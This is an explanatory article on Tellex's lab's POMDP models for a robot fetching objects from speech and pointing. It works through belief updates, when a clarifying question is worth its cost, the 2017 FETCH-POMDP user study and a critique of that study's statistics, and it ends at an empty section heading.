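# Stefanie Tellex's POMDP models for fetching objects from language and gesture

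## The fetching task and the systems that came before

Stefanie Tellex is a computer scientist at Brown University who works on robots that collaborate with people. In the mid-2010s, her Humans to Robots Lab developed a series of programs for a robot that hands over objects on request. Several of them are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are models for choosing actions when the true state is hidden and the robot must infer it from noisy observations. In these programs, the hidden state is the object the person wants. The best known, FETCH-POMDP (2017), lets the robot ask "this one?" when a question is worth the time it takes.

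A person stands in front of a table with a few objects on it, says something like "hand me the spoon", and perhaps points. The robot, a two-armed Baxter in these experiments, has to work out which object the person means and hand it over. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues describe what goes wrong in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, the paper that introduced FETCH-POMDP. Speech-to-text software gets words wrong, and body-tracking software is far worse than a human onlooker at interpreting a pointing arm. The request may also be ambiguous, as "the spoon" is when there are two spoons. Better sensors would reduce the speech and tracking errors, but only the person can supply the information missing from an ambiguous request.

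In *Tellex, Rosen, And Whitney Use Social Feedback To Help Robots Fetch Objects* (Stacey, 2017), Tellex said that robots easily make errors in fetching, either because they misunderstand or because the command is ambiguous. In those situations, she wanted the robot to signal its confusion and "ask a question rather than just fetching the wrong object". Eric Rosen, then an undergraduate in the lab, said that a robot that is already certain should not ask, since the question only takes up time. He added that when the request is ambiguous, a mistake can waste more time than a question would take.

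### Belief and the parts of a POMDP

To compare those costs, a robot needs a number for how sure it is. Suppose two identical markers lie on the table, one on the left and one on the right, and the person says "the marker, please". The robot's belief is its probability for each object being the one the person wants, which is now one half for each marker. Then the person's arm swings somewhat to the left. The robot has an observation model, which gives the likelihood of a word or gesture if the person wants a given object. Say this arm angle is twice as likely if the person wants the left marker as if they want the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, so the belief becomes 2/3 for the left marker and 1/3 for the right. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would move it to 4/5 and 1/5.

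A POMDP adds choices and their consequences to this updating. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave what became the standard account in artificial intelligence, with six components:

| Component | Meaning | With two markers |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world might be | The person wants the left one, or the right one |
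| Actions | What the robot can do | Hand over either marker, ask, wait |
| Transitions, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that action a turns state s into s′ | Asking leaves the person's wish as it was |
| Rewards, R(s, a) | The value of taking action a in state s | A gain for the right marker, a loss for the wrong one, a small cost for asking |
| Observations | What the robot can sense | Words, answers, arm angles |
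| Observation function, O(s′, a, o) | The chance of observation o after action a leads to s′ | "Yes" is likely if the robot asked about the right marker |

After taking action a and observing o, the robot replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's effects, the factor O weights each state by how well it fits the new evidence, and the denominator rescales the result. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that this belief, properly computed, contains everything in the robot's history that is relevant to the present state. A policy, the rule for choosing actions, can therefore work from the belief alone. It needs the whole belief because knowing only the most probable object would not tell the robot whether to act on it or to ask.

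Suppose, using invented rewards, that the robot gains 10 points for handing over the correct marker, loses 20 for the wrong one, and loses 3 for asking a question, and that it always hears the answer correctly. If its belief that the person wants the left marker is 2/3, handing that marker over has an expected value of 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. Asking first is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot should ask. At a belief of 0.95, handing the marker over immediately is worth 8.5 and asking is still worth 7, so it should act. The two options tie at a belief of 0.9. Now suppose the robot mishears the answer one time in ten and may ask only once. Asking is then worth 4 points at a belief of 2/3, and the tie falls to 0.8. The robot should act at a lower belief than before because a less reliable answer makes asking less useful.

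The 0.9 and the 0.8 follow from the rewards and the reliability of the answers, so nobody had to write them into the program. The framework is attractive for a robot that asks questions because Kaelbling and colleagues draw no line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Nearly every action does some of both. Stopping to ask for directions delays a robot, and if it drives on, it may crash and learn that it has entered a dead end. Planning this way takes a lot of computation, because beliefs form a continuum and a planner that looks several steps ahead has to consider what it might observe after each possible action, what it would do next, and so on.

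### Choosing the question: 2012 and 2013

Tellex's earlier work on questions dealt with choosing a good one, not with deciding whether to ask or act. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), the robot took a command in ordinary language, estimated how uncertain it was about what each phrase referred to, and asked about the most uncertain phrase. It then combined the command, the question and the answer in one probabilistic model, so that the answer refined its interpretation of the original words rather than simply replacing them.

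This line of work measures uncertainty by entropy. For a belief b over objects, entropy is H(b) = −Σ b(i) log₂ b(i), which is zero when one object is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With four equally likely objects (a red bowl, a blue bowl, a red spoon and a blue spoon), the entropy is 2 bits. "Is it a bowl?" leaves two candidates whatever the answer, so it removes 1 bit. "Is it the red bowl?" identifies the object one time in four and otherwise leaves three candidates, so it removes only about 0.8 bits on average. A robot choosing between them by expected entropy reduction would ask the first question. A 2013 follow-up led by Robin Deits used this method to choose both the type of question and its subject. It understood commands more accurately than the earlier work and asked fewer questions than simpler selection rules did.

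Hemachandra and Walter later wrote, in *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations*, that Deits and colleagues do not reason over when to ask questions, but simply ask them after the command. The marker example shows why entropy alone cannot determine when to ask. At a belief of 0.95, about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. A question with a reliable answer would remove all of it, but asking loses 1.5 points under the rewards above. An informative question never raises entropy on average, so a rule that only maximises the reduction in entropy gives no point at which to stop asking.

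Hemachandra and Walter's robot, a wheelchair on a guided tour of a building, decided at every step whether to keep following its guide or ask a question. It scored each question by its expected information gain minus a penalty that depended on how recently it had asked anything and how recently it had asked about the same place. In one run, the guide said that the lounge was down the hallway. After five questions, the robot gave one region a 99% likelihood of being the lounge, compared with 14% without questions. The method lets the robot decide when to ask, but its designers set by hand how to weigh information against annoyance, whereas in a fetching POMDP a question is valuable because it reduces the chance of fetching the wrong object.

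### Fusing words and pointing: the 2016 filter

A robot in a fetching task must also update its belief in real time as a person talks and moves. In *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016) did this with a Bayes filter, a program that updates the belief with every new observation. Their filter ran 14 times a second, using speech from a microphone and body positions from a Kinect depth camera.

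Each cycle has a time update followed by a measurement update. The time update allows for a small chance that the person now wants a different object. Without new evidence, a confident belief therefore decays at a tuned rate of about 10% a second, drifting back towards treating all objects as equally likely. This lets the robot recover quickly when the person does switch. The measurement update multiplies the belief by the likelihoods of the left arm's position, the right arm's position and the words, which it treats as independent given the object.

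The word model is a unigram model, which scores each word separately and ignores grammar. Its 16-word vocabulary included "bull" because the speech recogniser often produced that word when people said "bowl". For gesture, the filter draws a line from elbow to wrist and measures the angle between it and the direction of each object. Smaller angles score higher, following a bell curve. If the arm points well away from every object, the filter ignores the gesture, so that movements such as scratching one's nose don't count as requests.

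To test comprehension, the researchers put four objects about a foot apart on a table and indicated one with a laser pointer. Thirteen people each asked for the indicated object five times, however they liked, for a total of 65 trials. The object the filter rated most likely at the end of each trial was correct 46.15% of the time with language alone, 80% with gesture alone (52 trials) and 90.77% with both (59 trials), compared with 25% for guessing. Language alone did badly partly because many people said things like "hand me that" and relied on gesture to show which object they meant.

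A second version of the filter added context by counting which ingredients follow which in 42,212 online recipes. The researchers used these counts in the time update, so that a request for one ingredient shifted the belief about the next. They tested this only in simulation, with 70 pantry items, requests typed by online workers, and simulated pointing. When the request was ambiguous and there was no pointing, knowing how common each ingredient is in recipes raised accuracy from 48.0% to 52.7%, and knowing the previous ingredient raised it only to 53.1%. Clear requests left little room for improvement.

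Whitney and colleagues then ran 40 trials with the robot itself. Baxter handed over an object as soon as its belief in any one of four passed 70%. It chose correctly the first time in 80% of trials. In the other eight, it first handed over a wrong object, and the person kept asking until the right one came. In a further six, the robot did nothing after the first request, and the person had to try again. Whitney and colleagues attributed these failures to respond mostly to quick speech and gestures that the sensors missed. They attributed the wrong objects largely to the tracking software, which placed the person's skeleton slightly too high and so shifted the pointing line towards the object behind. A steady sensor error like this is a problem for any robot that asks only when it is unsure, because it can push the robot's belief in the wrong object past the threshold, so that the robot hands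 the object over without asking.

The 2016 robot could show confusion, and in the paper's illustration a person responds by pointing more clearly. But the robot could not ask questions, because its program did not include them among its options and had no way to work out whether one would be worth asking. The paper named a POMDP as the next step.

### Tracking what the person thinks the robot believes

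Emily Wu, a student in the lab, was already working on one. In 2015 she and colleagues had extended an earlier form of the filter into a POMDP that could ask yes-no questions. Wu generalised the idea in her thesis, *Social Feedback For Robotic Collaboration* (2016). She used the term social feedback for signals, including questions, that show a person what the robot has or has not understood. She was motivated partly by a 2004 experiment by the psycholinguists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, in which one person built a Lego model to another's instructions. No model came out completely right when the instructions were prerecorded, and errors fell by a factor of eight when the two people could respond to each other.

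Wu's robot could look at an object, point at one, or say that it believed the wanted object had some property, such as being red. It could also wait, or pick up an object and deliver it. The state contains the object the person wants, the objects still on the table and, unusually, β, the person's belief about which object the robot will hand over. The person can judge this only from what the robot does, so Wu updates β by Bayes' rule too, using the robot's looks, gestures and statements as evidence.

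β matters because it affects what the person says next. Wu assumes that people choose signals that would lead the robot, as they imagine it, to the right object. If the person wants object i, the chance of signal o is proportional to

p(o | i) β(i) / Σⱼ p(o | j) β(j)

which is the probability that a robot with belief β would give to i after receiving o.

Wu's example uses pairs of letters, but the same reasoning applies to the four bowls and spoons. The person wants the red bowl and has said "red", so the robot gives one half each to the red bowl and the red spoon. If the robot waits, the person has no sign that it understood, and β is still even across all four objects. Saying "red" again or saying "bowl" would each bring the imagined robot to one half on the red bowl, so the person is equally likely to say either, and half the time the robot learns nothing new. If the robot instead says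 it believes the object is red, β covers only the two red objects. Another "red" would leave the imagined robot at one half, while "bowl" would take it to certainty. After rescaling, the chance of the useful word rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The robot's statement makes the person more likely to supply the missing information, as a question might, and the planner can find this without a programmed rule to announce what the robot has understood.

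But finding it takes a lot of computing. Each possible robot signal leads to a different β, each β changes the chances of every possible reply, and the planner has to follow these branches forward. Wu first tried a fast approximate planner that samples random continuations. She had set the penalty for delivering a wrong object at −50, against +10 for the right one, and random continuations ran into that penalty so often that the planner misjudged its options. In a toy version of the task, it picked correctly only 25% of the time, about twice the rate of chance. She went back to a slower method, which needed several minutes for each action and planned only two actions ahead. This was too slow to test with people, so she tested the 2016 model only in simulation.

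In the toy version, social feedback sharply cut the number of actions before the first correct delivery and left accuracy unchanged. In the full version, with four objects and a few randomly chosen social actions, accuracy rose by a small but statistically significant amount, and the first correct delivery took slightly less than one action longer. These results show that the signals can help when the person is simulated. They don't show whether real people choose their words based on what the robot seems to believe, and there was little evidence from live users. A study of an earlier version with six participants had found a slight gain in speed, which Wu thought was probably not significant.

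She thought the model could be made usable with either a better approximate planner or a policy computed in advance and stored for each belief, as in the 2015 version. In the 2017 paper, Whitney and colleagues instead attributed the slow planning to the size of the state space, so they shrank it. FETCH-POMDP drops β and stores only the last object the robot asked about.

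## How FETCH-POMDP decides whether to act, wait or ask

FETCH-POMDP's state consists of the object the person wants, which is hidden, and the last object the robot asked about, which the robot always knows. The robot must remember what it asked to interpret a "no". With six objects on the table there are 6 × 7 = 42 possible states, counting "nothing asked yet", but only the wanted object is uncertain, so the belief is just six probabilities. Tracking a single remembered object takes much less computation than tracking β did in Wu's model, and this makes live planning possible.

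The robot can pick an object, which ends the interaction. It can also point at an object and ask "this one?", or wait for one time step. With six objects, it has 13 possible actions. The model assumes that the person's wish never changes and that the person always understands which object the robot is asking about. Whitney and colleagues note that the second assumption would be unsafe over a noisy phone line, but their users could see and hear the robot clearly.

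The robot earns 10 points for picking the right object and loses 12.5 for picking the wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting. The researchers based these values on the number of seconds each action takes, then adjusted them in simulated trials and a small pilot study to make interactions as short and accurate as possible. They did this for all the versions of the robot they planned to compare, including ones that never asked or always asked. They didn't measure how much people mind being asked a question or given the wrong object.

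### Evidence from words, answers and pointing

The program sorts the person's words into two groups. "Yes", "yeah", "sure" and "yup" count as positive responses, and "no", "nope", "other" and "not" as negative ones. Everything else counts as description. Each object has a list of words that people may use for it, and if the person wants object i, the probability of a descriptive word w is

p(w | i) = (m + α) / (|Vᵢ| + α|W|)

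Here m is 1 if the word is on the object's list and 0 if it isn't, |Vᵢ| is the length of that list, |W| is the size of the whole vocabulary, and α is 0.2. The α keeps every probability above zero, so one misheard word cannot rule an object out. If two lists are equally long, a word on only one of them favours that object by 6 to 1 (1.2 to 0.2). The model multiplies the probabilities of separate words, so two such words favour it by 36 to 1.

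Responses depend on what the robot last asked:

| Last question | Chance that a response word is positive | Chance that it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| About the wanted object | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| About another object | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A "yes" therefore favours the object in question over any other by 99 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than a descriptive word.

For pointing, the program draws a line from the person's head to the wrist and measures the angle between that line and the direction of each object. The likelihood follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. If the line is more than 0.3 radians from every object, the program treats the person as not pointing.

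A gesture is more informative when the objects are farther apart as seen from where the person stands. If a person 1.22 m away points exactly at one of two markers 45 cm apart, the directions to the markers differ by about 0.35 radians, and a single reading favours the correct marker by about 16 to 1. If the markers are 15 cm apart and the person is 3.2 m away, the ratio is only about 1.05 to 1. Whitney and colleagues describe a demonstration video from the lab in which the robot picks immediately when the user is close and asks a question when the user stands farther away.

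The model also assumes a 0.95 probability of receiving speech at each time step and a 0.1 probability of receiving a pointing gesture. These probabilities are the same for every object, so they cancel out when the robot updates its belief. They matter in planning, when the robot simulates what the person might do next.

### Planning two actions ahead

A person could say any number of things and point at any angle, so the robot cannot consider every possible reply. It samples replies instead, using the method from Kearns, Mansour and Ng's *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2001). Starting from its current belief, the robot simulates each of the 13 actions and draws ten random replies to each. It updates the belief for every reply, then simulates all 13 actions again. It then works backwards to find the best first action, taking the best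 action at each later point and averaging over the replies.

Kearns and colleagues proved that the running time of this method doesn't depend on the number of states, which suits a POMDP because its beliefs form a continuum. But the time grows exponentially with depth. With 13 actions and ten samples, each further step multiplies the work by 130, from 16,900 simulated steps at depth 2 to about 2.2 million at depth 3. The proof also guarantees near-optimal choices only for trees far deeper than these. Whitney and colleagues chose depth 2 and ten samples because, with those settings, the robot acted sensibly in simulations and the pilot study and still responded in real time. To save more time, they limited each simulated reply to one descriptive word and one response word.

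A depth of 2 covers one action and one follow-up, and everything after that counts as zero. This is just enough to compare picking now with asking first and then picking.

### When a question is worth its cost

The rewards and probabilities in the 2017 paper imply a threshold of belief below which the robot should ask, although the paper doesn't state it. The calculations from here on use those values but aren't in the paper. Suppose only two objects are in contention and the robot gives the likelier one a probability of p. Picking it is worth 10p − 12.5(1 − p), or 22.5p − 12.5. If the robot asks about it and gets an answer straight away, following that answer will be right 99% of the time. Asking is then worth 22.5 × 0.99 − 12.5 − 6, or about 3.8, for any p up to 0.99. The two options are worth the same at p ≈ 0.72, so the robot should ask below that and pick above it.

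More generally, if answers are right with probability a, a question costs q and a wrong pick costs W, the threshold is a − q/(10 + W). It moves as follows when one number changes at a time:

| Setting | Ask below |
|---|---|
| As tuned in the paper | 0.72 |
| Wrong pick costs 25 | 0.82 |
| Wrong pick costs 50 | 0.89 |
| Question costs 3 | 0.86 |
| Question costs 1 | 0.95 |
| Answers are right 90% of the time | 0.63 |

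A robot that refused to pick until it was 95% sure would be acting as if a question cost only 0.9 points, not 6.

The idea of setting such thresholds by comparing expected utilities is older than FETCH-POMDP. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described an email assistant from the late 1990s that could do nothing, ask the user about scheduling a meeting, or open the calendar without asking. The comparison gave it one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. The threshold for acting rose when an unwanted calendar window would be more annoying, such as when the user was concentrating on something else. In Horvitz's scheme, a designer or user supplies the value of asking, whereas FETCH-POMDP calculates it from what the robot could do with the answer.

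*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same calculation to assistants built from language models. A question's value is the expected improvement from acting after the answer instead of now, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the penalty for asking. With FETCH-POMDP's numbers and two markers at a probability of 0.5 each, the improvement is about 11 points, well above the 6-point penalty. At 0.8 and 0.2 it is about 4.3 points, so the robot should pick the likelier marker.

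Some evidence suggests that this works better than asking until uncertainty is low enough. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues tested a value-based program called REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. Two rules based on uncertainty reached nearly the same accuracy, but with one of the underlying models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, much like FETCH-POMDP, which its developers call "tractable but myopic".

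People also consider how bad a mistake would be. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and had them rate how likely they would be to act or to ask. Some mistakes were minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes made people more inclined to ask, though the estimated effect was only about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Ambiguity mattered more, as a second possible meaning raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, though a third raised it no further.

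That last result makes sense for a question like "Which cabinet?", which one answer can settle however many cabinets there are. But FETCH-POMDP asks "This one?", and its threshold shifts with the number of rival objects. Suppose the robot gives one object a probability of 0.70. If a single rival has the other 0.30, the robot should ask, because a "no" would identify the rival as the right object. If five rivals share the 0.30 equally, a "no" would leave the robot with five equally likely objects. Asking is then worth about 0.6 points, while picking is still worth 3.25, so the robot should pick. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed cut-off on one probability isn't guaranteed to be optimal when other factors affecting an action's value can vary.

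With three identical markers, planning only two steps ahead misses a better plan. If each marker has a probability of one third, picking one is worth −5. Asking about one and then taking the best second action is worth about −3.4, because a "no" still leaves two candidates. Waiting twice is worth −2, so an exact two-step planner would wait. Asking, asking again after a "no", and then picking is worth about −0.4, but that takes three actions. In practice, the robot would often ask anyway, because its estimate from ten random samples is so rough. The paper's own objects came in identical pairs, for which one question is usually enough. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) criticises FETCH-POMDP for relying on this fixed question, which later models replaced.

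### How "no" identifies the other marker

Whitney and colleagues illustrate their model with a person who asks for a marker when there are two. The robot points at one and asks "this one?", the person says no, and the robot hands over the other. They call this an implicature, because the person never said "the other marker" and the robot infers it by assuming the person is cooperating. They stress that they didn't program this inference.

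Suppose the table holds two bowls, two spoons and two identical green markers, all equally likely at first. The person says "green marker", and both words appear only on the markers' lists. Each marker gets a weight of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and each other object gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After rescaling, the probability is about 0.47 for each marker and 0.01 for each other object. Picking a marker is worth about −1.8, waiting about −2 and asking about 2.6, so the robot asks about one of the markers.

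When the person says "no", the robot multiplies the probability of that marker by 0.01 and the probability of every other object by 0.99. The other marker's probability rises to about 0.89, and picking it is now worth about 7.6 points. This marker is more likely than a spoon because the belief still contains the evidence from the original request. The "no" scales both of their probabilities equally.

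This is a modest form of implicature. The robot only has to assume that the "no" is true and that the request still stands. Unlike Wu's model, FETCH-POMDP doesn't consider why the person chose one word over another. In its formula, people are just as likely to say "marker" when there are two markers as when there is one. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues later restored part of this reasoning in *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, using a formula in which people prefer words that would lead a listener to the right object.

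### How well the assumptions hold

The robot knows in advance which objects are on the table, where they are and which words describe them. If the person wants something else, the robot's probabilities for the known objects still have to add up to one, so it may become confident in one of them. The word formula also favours objects with shorter word lists whenever the person says a word that is on none of the lists. For example, if one object has four words on its list, another has eight, and the vocabulary has 20 words, a word on neither list, such as "please", favours the first object by 1.5 to 1. A long, polite request could therefore shift the belief quite a lot without describing any object.

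Ignoring grammar causes plainer errors. If someone begins with "not the spoon", the word "not" has no effect because the robot hasn't asked anything yet, and "spoon" makes the spoons six times as likely relative to the other objects. "The spoon to the left of the bowl" matches the spoons and the bowls equally well, so it doesn't help the robot tell them apart. The robot can recover from either mistake by asking a question, if it is still uncertain enough for asking to be worthwhile.

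FETCH-POMDP treats the desired object as fixed, whereas in the 2016 filter confidence faded over time. An object that the person has rejected therefore stays unlikely, as the marker example requires. But if the person changes their mind, the old evidence still counts in full against the new object.

The model also treats all its observations as independent once the wanted object is known. If someone says "marker" three times in frustration, the model counts this as 216 to 1 evidence for a marker over a bowl, although the second and third times add little. It also overcounts a pointing gesture held over several time steps, so the effect of a steady tracking error, like the one in the 2016 robot trials, grows with every reading. He, Tellex and Liu (2026) name independence as a limitation of their more recent model in *LEGS-POMDP*, because it ignores the link between pointing and phrases that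 depend on it, such as "that one".

Pointing may also be much less accurate than the model assumes. The researchers chose a spread of 0.15 radians because it gave the fastest and most accurate interactions in the pilot study, and did not derive it from measured pointing errors. Whitney and colleagues had used 1.0 radian in the 2016 filter so that an arm swinging past an object would not shift the belief too far, and Rosen and colleagues later used 0.06. When He and colleagues measured pointing on a public dataset, lines from the eye or nose to the wrist missed the target direction by 23 to 24 degrees on average, or about 0.4 radians. The comparison is rough because they used different tracking software and scenes, but the difference could matter. If two objects are 0.3 radians apart, a reading aimed exactly at one of them favours it by about 7 to 1 with a spread of 0.15 radians, but by only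 1.3 to 1 with a spread of 0.4.

The 0.99 for answers is based on the assumption that people reply truthfully. It leaves almost no room for speech recognition errors, which occurred in the trials. If the robot gets the right answer only 90% of the time, a question is worth about 1.8 points, not the 3.8 that the planner calculates. The robot will then ask at beliefs between 0.63 and 0.72, where picking would be better. A wrong answer is also hard to undo, because the robot treats it as 99 to 1 evidence and will usually then pick.

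The planner also assumes that an answer will arrive promptly. Rosen and colleagues lowered the chance of a response in any one time step to 0.6. With that chance and FETCH-POMDP's rewards, a robot planning two steps ahead would ask only when its confidence in its best guess was below about 0.55, because a late answer falls outside its planning horizon. If it could wait for the answer, it would ask below about 0.69. Rosen and colleagues avoided the short horizon by computing the policy before the interaction began, which took almost an hour and a half for the version that asked by pointing or looking.

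Finally, the model treats every pick as the end of the interaction. A person who receives the wrong spoon can say so, as people did with the 2016 robot. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included such corrections in their planner, REVOIR. When simulated users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections, while the other methods they compared needed more. In FETCH-POMDP, an easy correction would amount to a smaller penalty for a wrong pick. If that penalty were 5 points instead of 12.5, the robot should ask only when its confidence is below about 0.59.

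## What the user studies measured

In 2017, Whitney and colleagues compared FETCH-POMDP with two simpler robots. One never asked questions. The other always asked at least one question, about the object it rated most likely, and kept asking until it was 95% confident. The first comparison tested whether asking questions helps, and the second tested whether it also helps to choose when to ask them.

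Sixteen people each made 54 requests to a Baxter robot, 18 with each behaviour. The table held two black plastic bowls, two green markers and two silver spoons, and only position distinguished the objects in each pair. Each person followed a shuffled list in which every object appeared three times per behaviour. The experimenters told people to treat the robot as they would a person. The measured time ran from the start of the request until the robot announced its choice, so it excludes the handover and any effort to correct a mistake.

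### Two layouts

Eight people saw an unambiguous layout, and eight others saw an ambiguous one. The researchers would have preferred to show everyone both, but that would have taken about an hour per person, and they worried about fatigue.

In the unambiguous layout, the objects lay 45 cm apart along an arc, with identical ones well separated, and the person stood 1.22 m away. With this spacing, a single reading of a well-aimed arm raises the model's belief from 0.5 to 0.94.

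In the ambiguous layout, the objects lay 15 cm apart in a straight row, with identical ones side by side, and the person stood 3.2 m away. At that distance, one reading barely distinguishes neighbouring objects. It would take about 20 perfectly aimed readings to raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.72, where FETCH-POMDP picks an object instead of asking. Even between the objects at opposite ends of the row, a reading favours one over the other by only about 3 to 1. The researchers couldn't put the objects closer together because people would not have been able to tell which one the robot was pointing at.

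### Results

Whitney and colleagues give an average for each layout and the differences between behaviours. Together, these imply roughly the following:

| | Never ask | Fixed asking | FETCH-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, accuracy | 82–83% | 88–90% | 93–94% |
| Ambiguous, mean time | 8.57 s | 10.21 s | 9.16 s |
| Unambiguous, accuracy | above 97% | above 97% | above 97% |
| Unambiguous, mean time | 5.20 s | 7.83 s | 4.55 s |

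The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between matched measurements by size to check whether they tend to go in one direction. The p-value is the chance of a tendency at least this strong if the two behaviours performed equally well.

In the ambiguous layout, FETCH-POMDP was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than never asking (p = 0.003). It was also 0.59 seconds slower, though that difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06). It was 1.05 seconds faster than fixed asking (p = 0.03), with no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.14).

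The silent robot was slightly faster, but that comparison ignores the time needed to correct its mistakes. It chose the wrong object in about 11 more trials out of every 100 than FETCH-POMDP did, so FETCH-POMDP is faster overall if correcting a mistake takes more than about 5.3 seconds. Still, the silent robot did better than expected from the angles. Words could identify a spoon but not which spoon, so a robot relying on speech alone would have been right about half the time. Pointing must have helped a good deal, presumably because the robot collected many readings while it waited.

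In the unambiguous layout, FETCH-POMDP was 3.28 seconds faster than fixed asking (p = 3.62 × 10⁻²²), with no significant differences in accuracy. It was also about 0.65 seconds faster on average than never asking, which surprised the researchers. They explain that the robot that never asked was occasionally unsure and could only wait, while the person didn't realise it needed more information, so the interaction stalled. The difference was not significant on a rank-based test (p = 0.89), but a few long stalls can raise an average without much affecting such a test.

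Across both layouts, FETCH-POMDP was 2.17 seconds faster than fixed asking, a saving of about 25%. That figure depends on the even split between layouts, because the saving was about 42% where pointing was clear and 10% where it wasn't. Most of the gain therefore came from skipping unnecessary questions.

The paper also reports that FETCH-POMDP was 5.21% faster than never asking, but the same sentence gives the difference as 0.03 seconds, which is less than half a percent of the average time. The percentage is almost certainly a gain in accuracy, because each behaviour had 288 trials and 15 extra correct choices out of 288 is 5.21%.

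### Why more questions may not help

Whitney and colleagues had expected fixed asking to be the most accurate behaviour in the ambiguous layout, since more questions should remove more confusion. They attribute its lower average to speech recognition. The software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", and every extra question added another chance of error. If the software got one answer in ten wrong, for example, there would be a 27% chance of at least one error in three questions.

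The marker example shows why the fixed-asking robot asks extra questions. After "green marker" and a "no" to the first marker, the robot's belief that the user wants the other marker is about 89%. FETCH-POMDP picks that marker, but the fixed-asking robot asks again because its belief is below 95%, and it has to hear another answer correctly. In the unambiguous layout, pointing was clear enough evidence that the fixed-asking robot rarely needed a second question, and mishearing made no noticeable difference to its accuracy.

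This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Whitney and colleagues don't report how many questions each robot asked or how often the software misheard the answers, and the accuracy gap they are explaining wasn't statistically significant. Their example also explains slowness better than wrong choices. FETCH-POMDP's observation model treats "hand" as a description, which has little effect unless the word is on some object's list, so the robot mostly just misses a "yes". A wrong choice would usually require a more damaging error, such as a misheard word that matches another object.

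Later research gives other reasons to limit how many questions a robot asks. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that questions which are hard to answer produce wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. They therefore choose questions partly by how easy they are to answer. In *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people over a series of tasks, the assistant that asked most often was among the more accurate, but another asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. Two trained assistants achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

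### What people thought the robot understood

After their trials, all 16 people correctly said the robot understood pointing and the names of objects. Six also thought it understood phrases such as "to the left of x", though it could not. According to Brown University's 2017 press release about the study, *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently*, participants also thought the robot might be following their eyes.

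The mistake is understandable because many people said things like "the spoon to the left of the bowl", and the robot often chose the right spoon. It had picked out the words "spoon" and "bowl", combined them with the pointing and perhaps asked a question, but from the outside this looks much like understanding the sentence.

Whitney and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes a robot seem more competent. The study can't show whether the questions caused that impression, because every participant tried all three robot behaviours before answering the survey. Someone might have formed the impression while using the silent robot, which was also right most of the time. It is also unclear whether the overestimate is desirable. A person who believes that "on the left" is enough may stop pointing, and the robot would lose its only evidence for telling two spoons apart.

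In The Brown Daily Herald's *Humans To Robots Lab advances robot's fetching ability*, Whitney said people enjoyed the interaction more because it felt "like a real conversation". The research paper reports no ratings of enjoyment.

### How strong the evidence is

The very small p-values are suspicious with only eight people per layout. If each person contributes one average per behaviour, the signed-rank test uses only eight differences. Its lowest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, which occurs only when all eight people differ in the same direction. The paper's p-values of 0.003 and 3.62 × 10⁻²² are both lower, so the researchers seem to have treated individual trials as independent, which gives 144 pairs per layout from eight people.

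Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in biology in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, where researchers count repeated measurements as if each came from a separate subject. Trials from one person tend to resemble each other because that person may speak clearly or point badly throughout. If differences between two behaviours had a correlation of just 0.1 within each person, 144 differences would carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. A simple remedy, recommended in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, is to average the repeated measurements so that each subject contributes one value.

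Some of the results would probably survive this. The 3.28-second advantage over fixed asking is large and seems unlikely to be an accident, since one robot had to ask a question every time and the other could skip it. The 11-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because it amounts to 16 trials out of 144, and a couple of people whom the silent robot had trouble interpreting could account for much of it. However, in the paper's plot of each person's averages, those for FETCH-POMDP cluster at high accuracy and short times, with less spread than those for the other behaviours. The 1.05-second advantage in the ambiguous layout is the weakest result, because its p-value of 0.03 was already close to the usual limit of 0.05.

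Whitney and colleagues had predicted that FETCH-POMDP would be as accurate as fixed asking in the ambiguous layout, and they count the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.14) as confirmation. But a study this small could easily miss a real difference in either direction. The paper also doesn't give the order in which people used the three behaviours, so practice may have affected the results.

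### What the press reported

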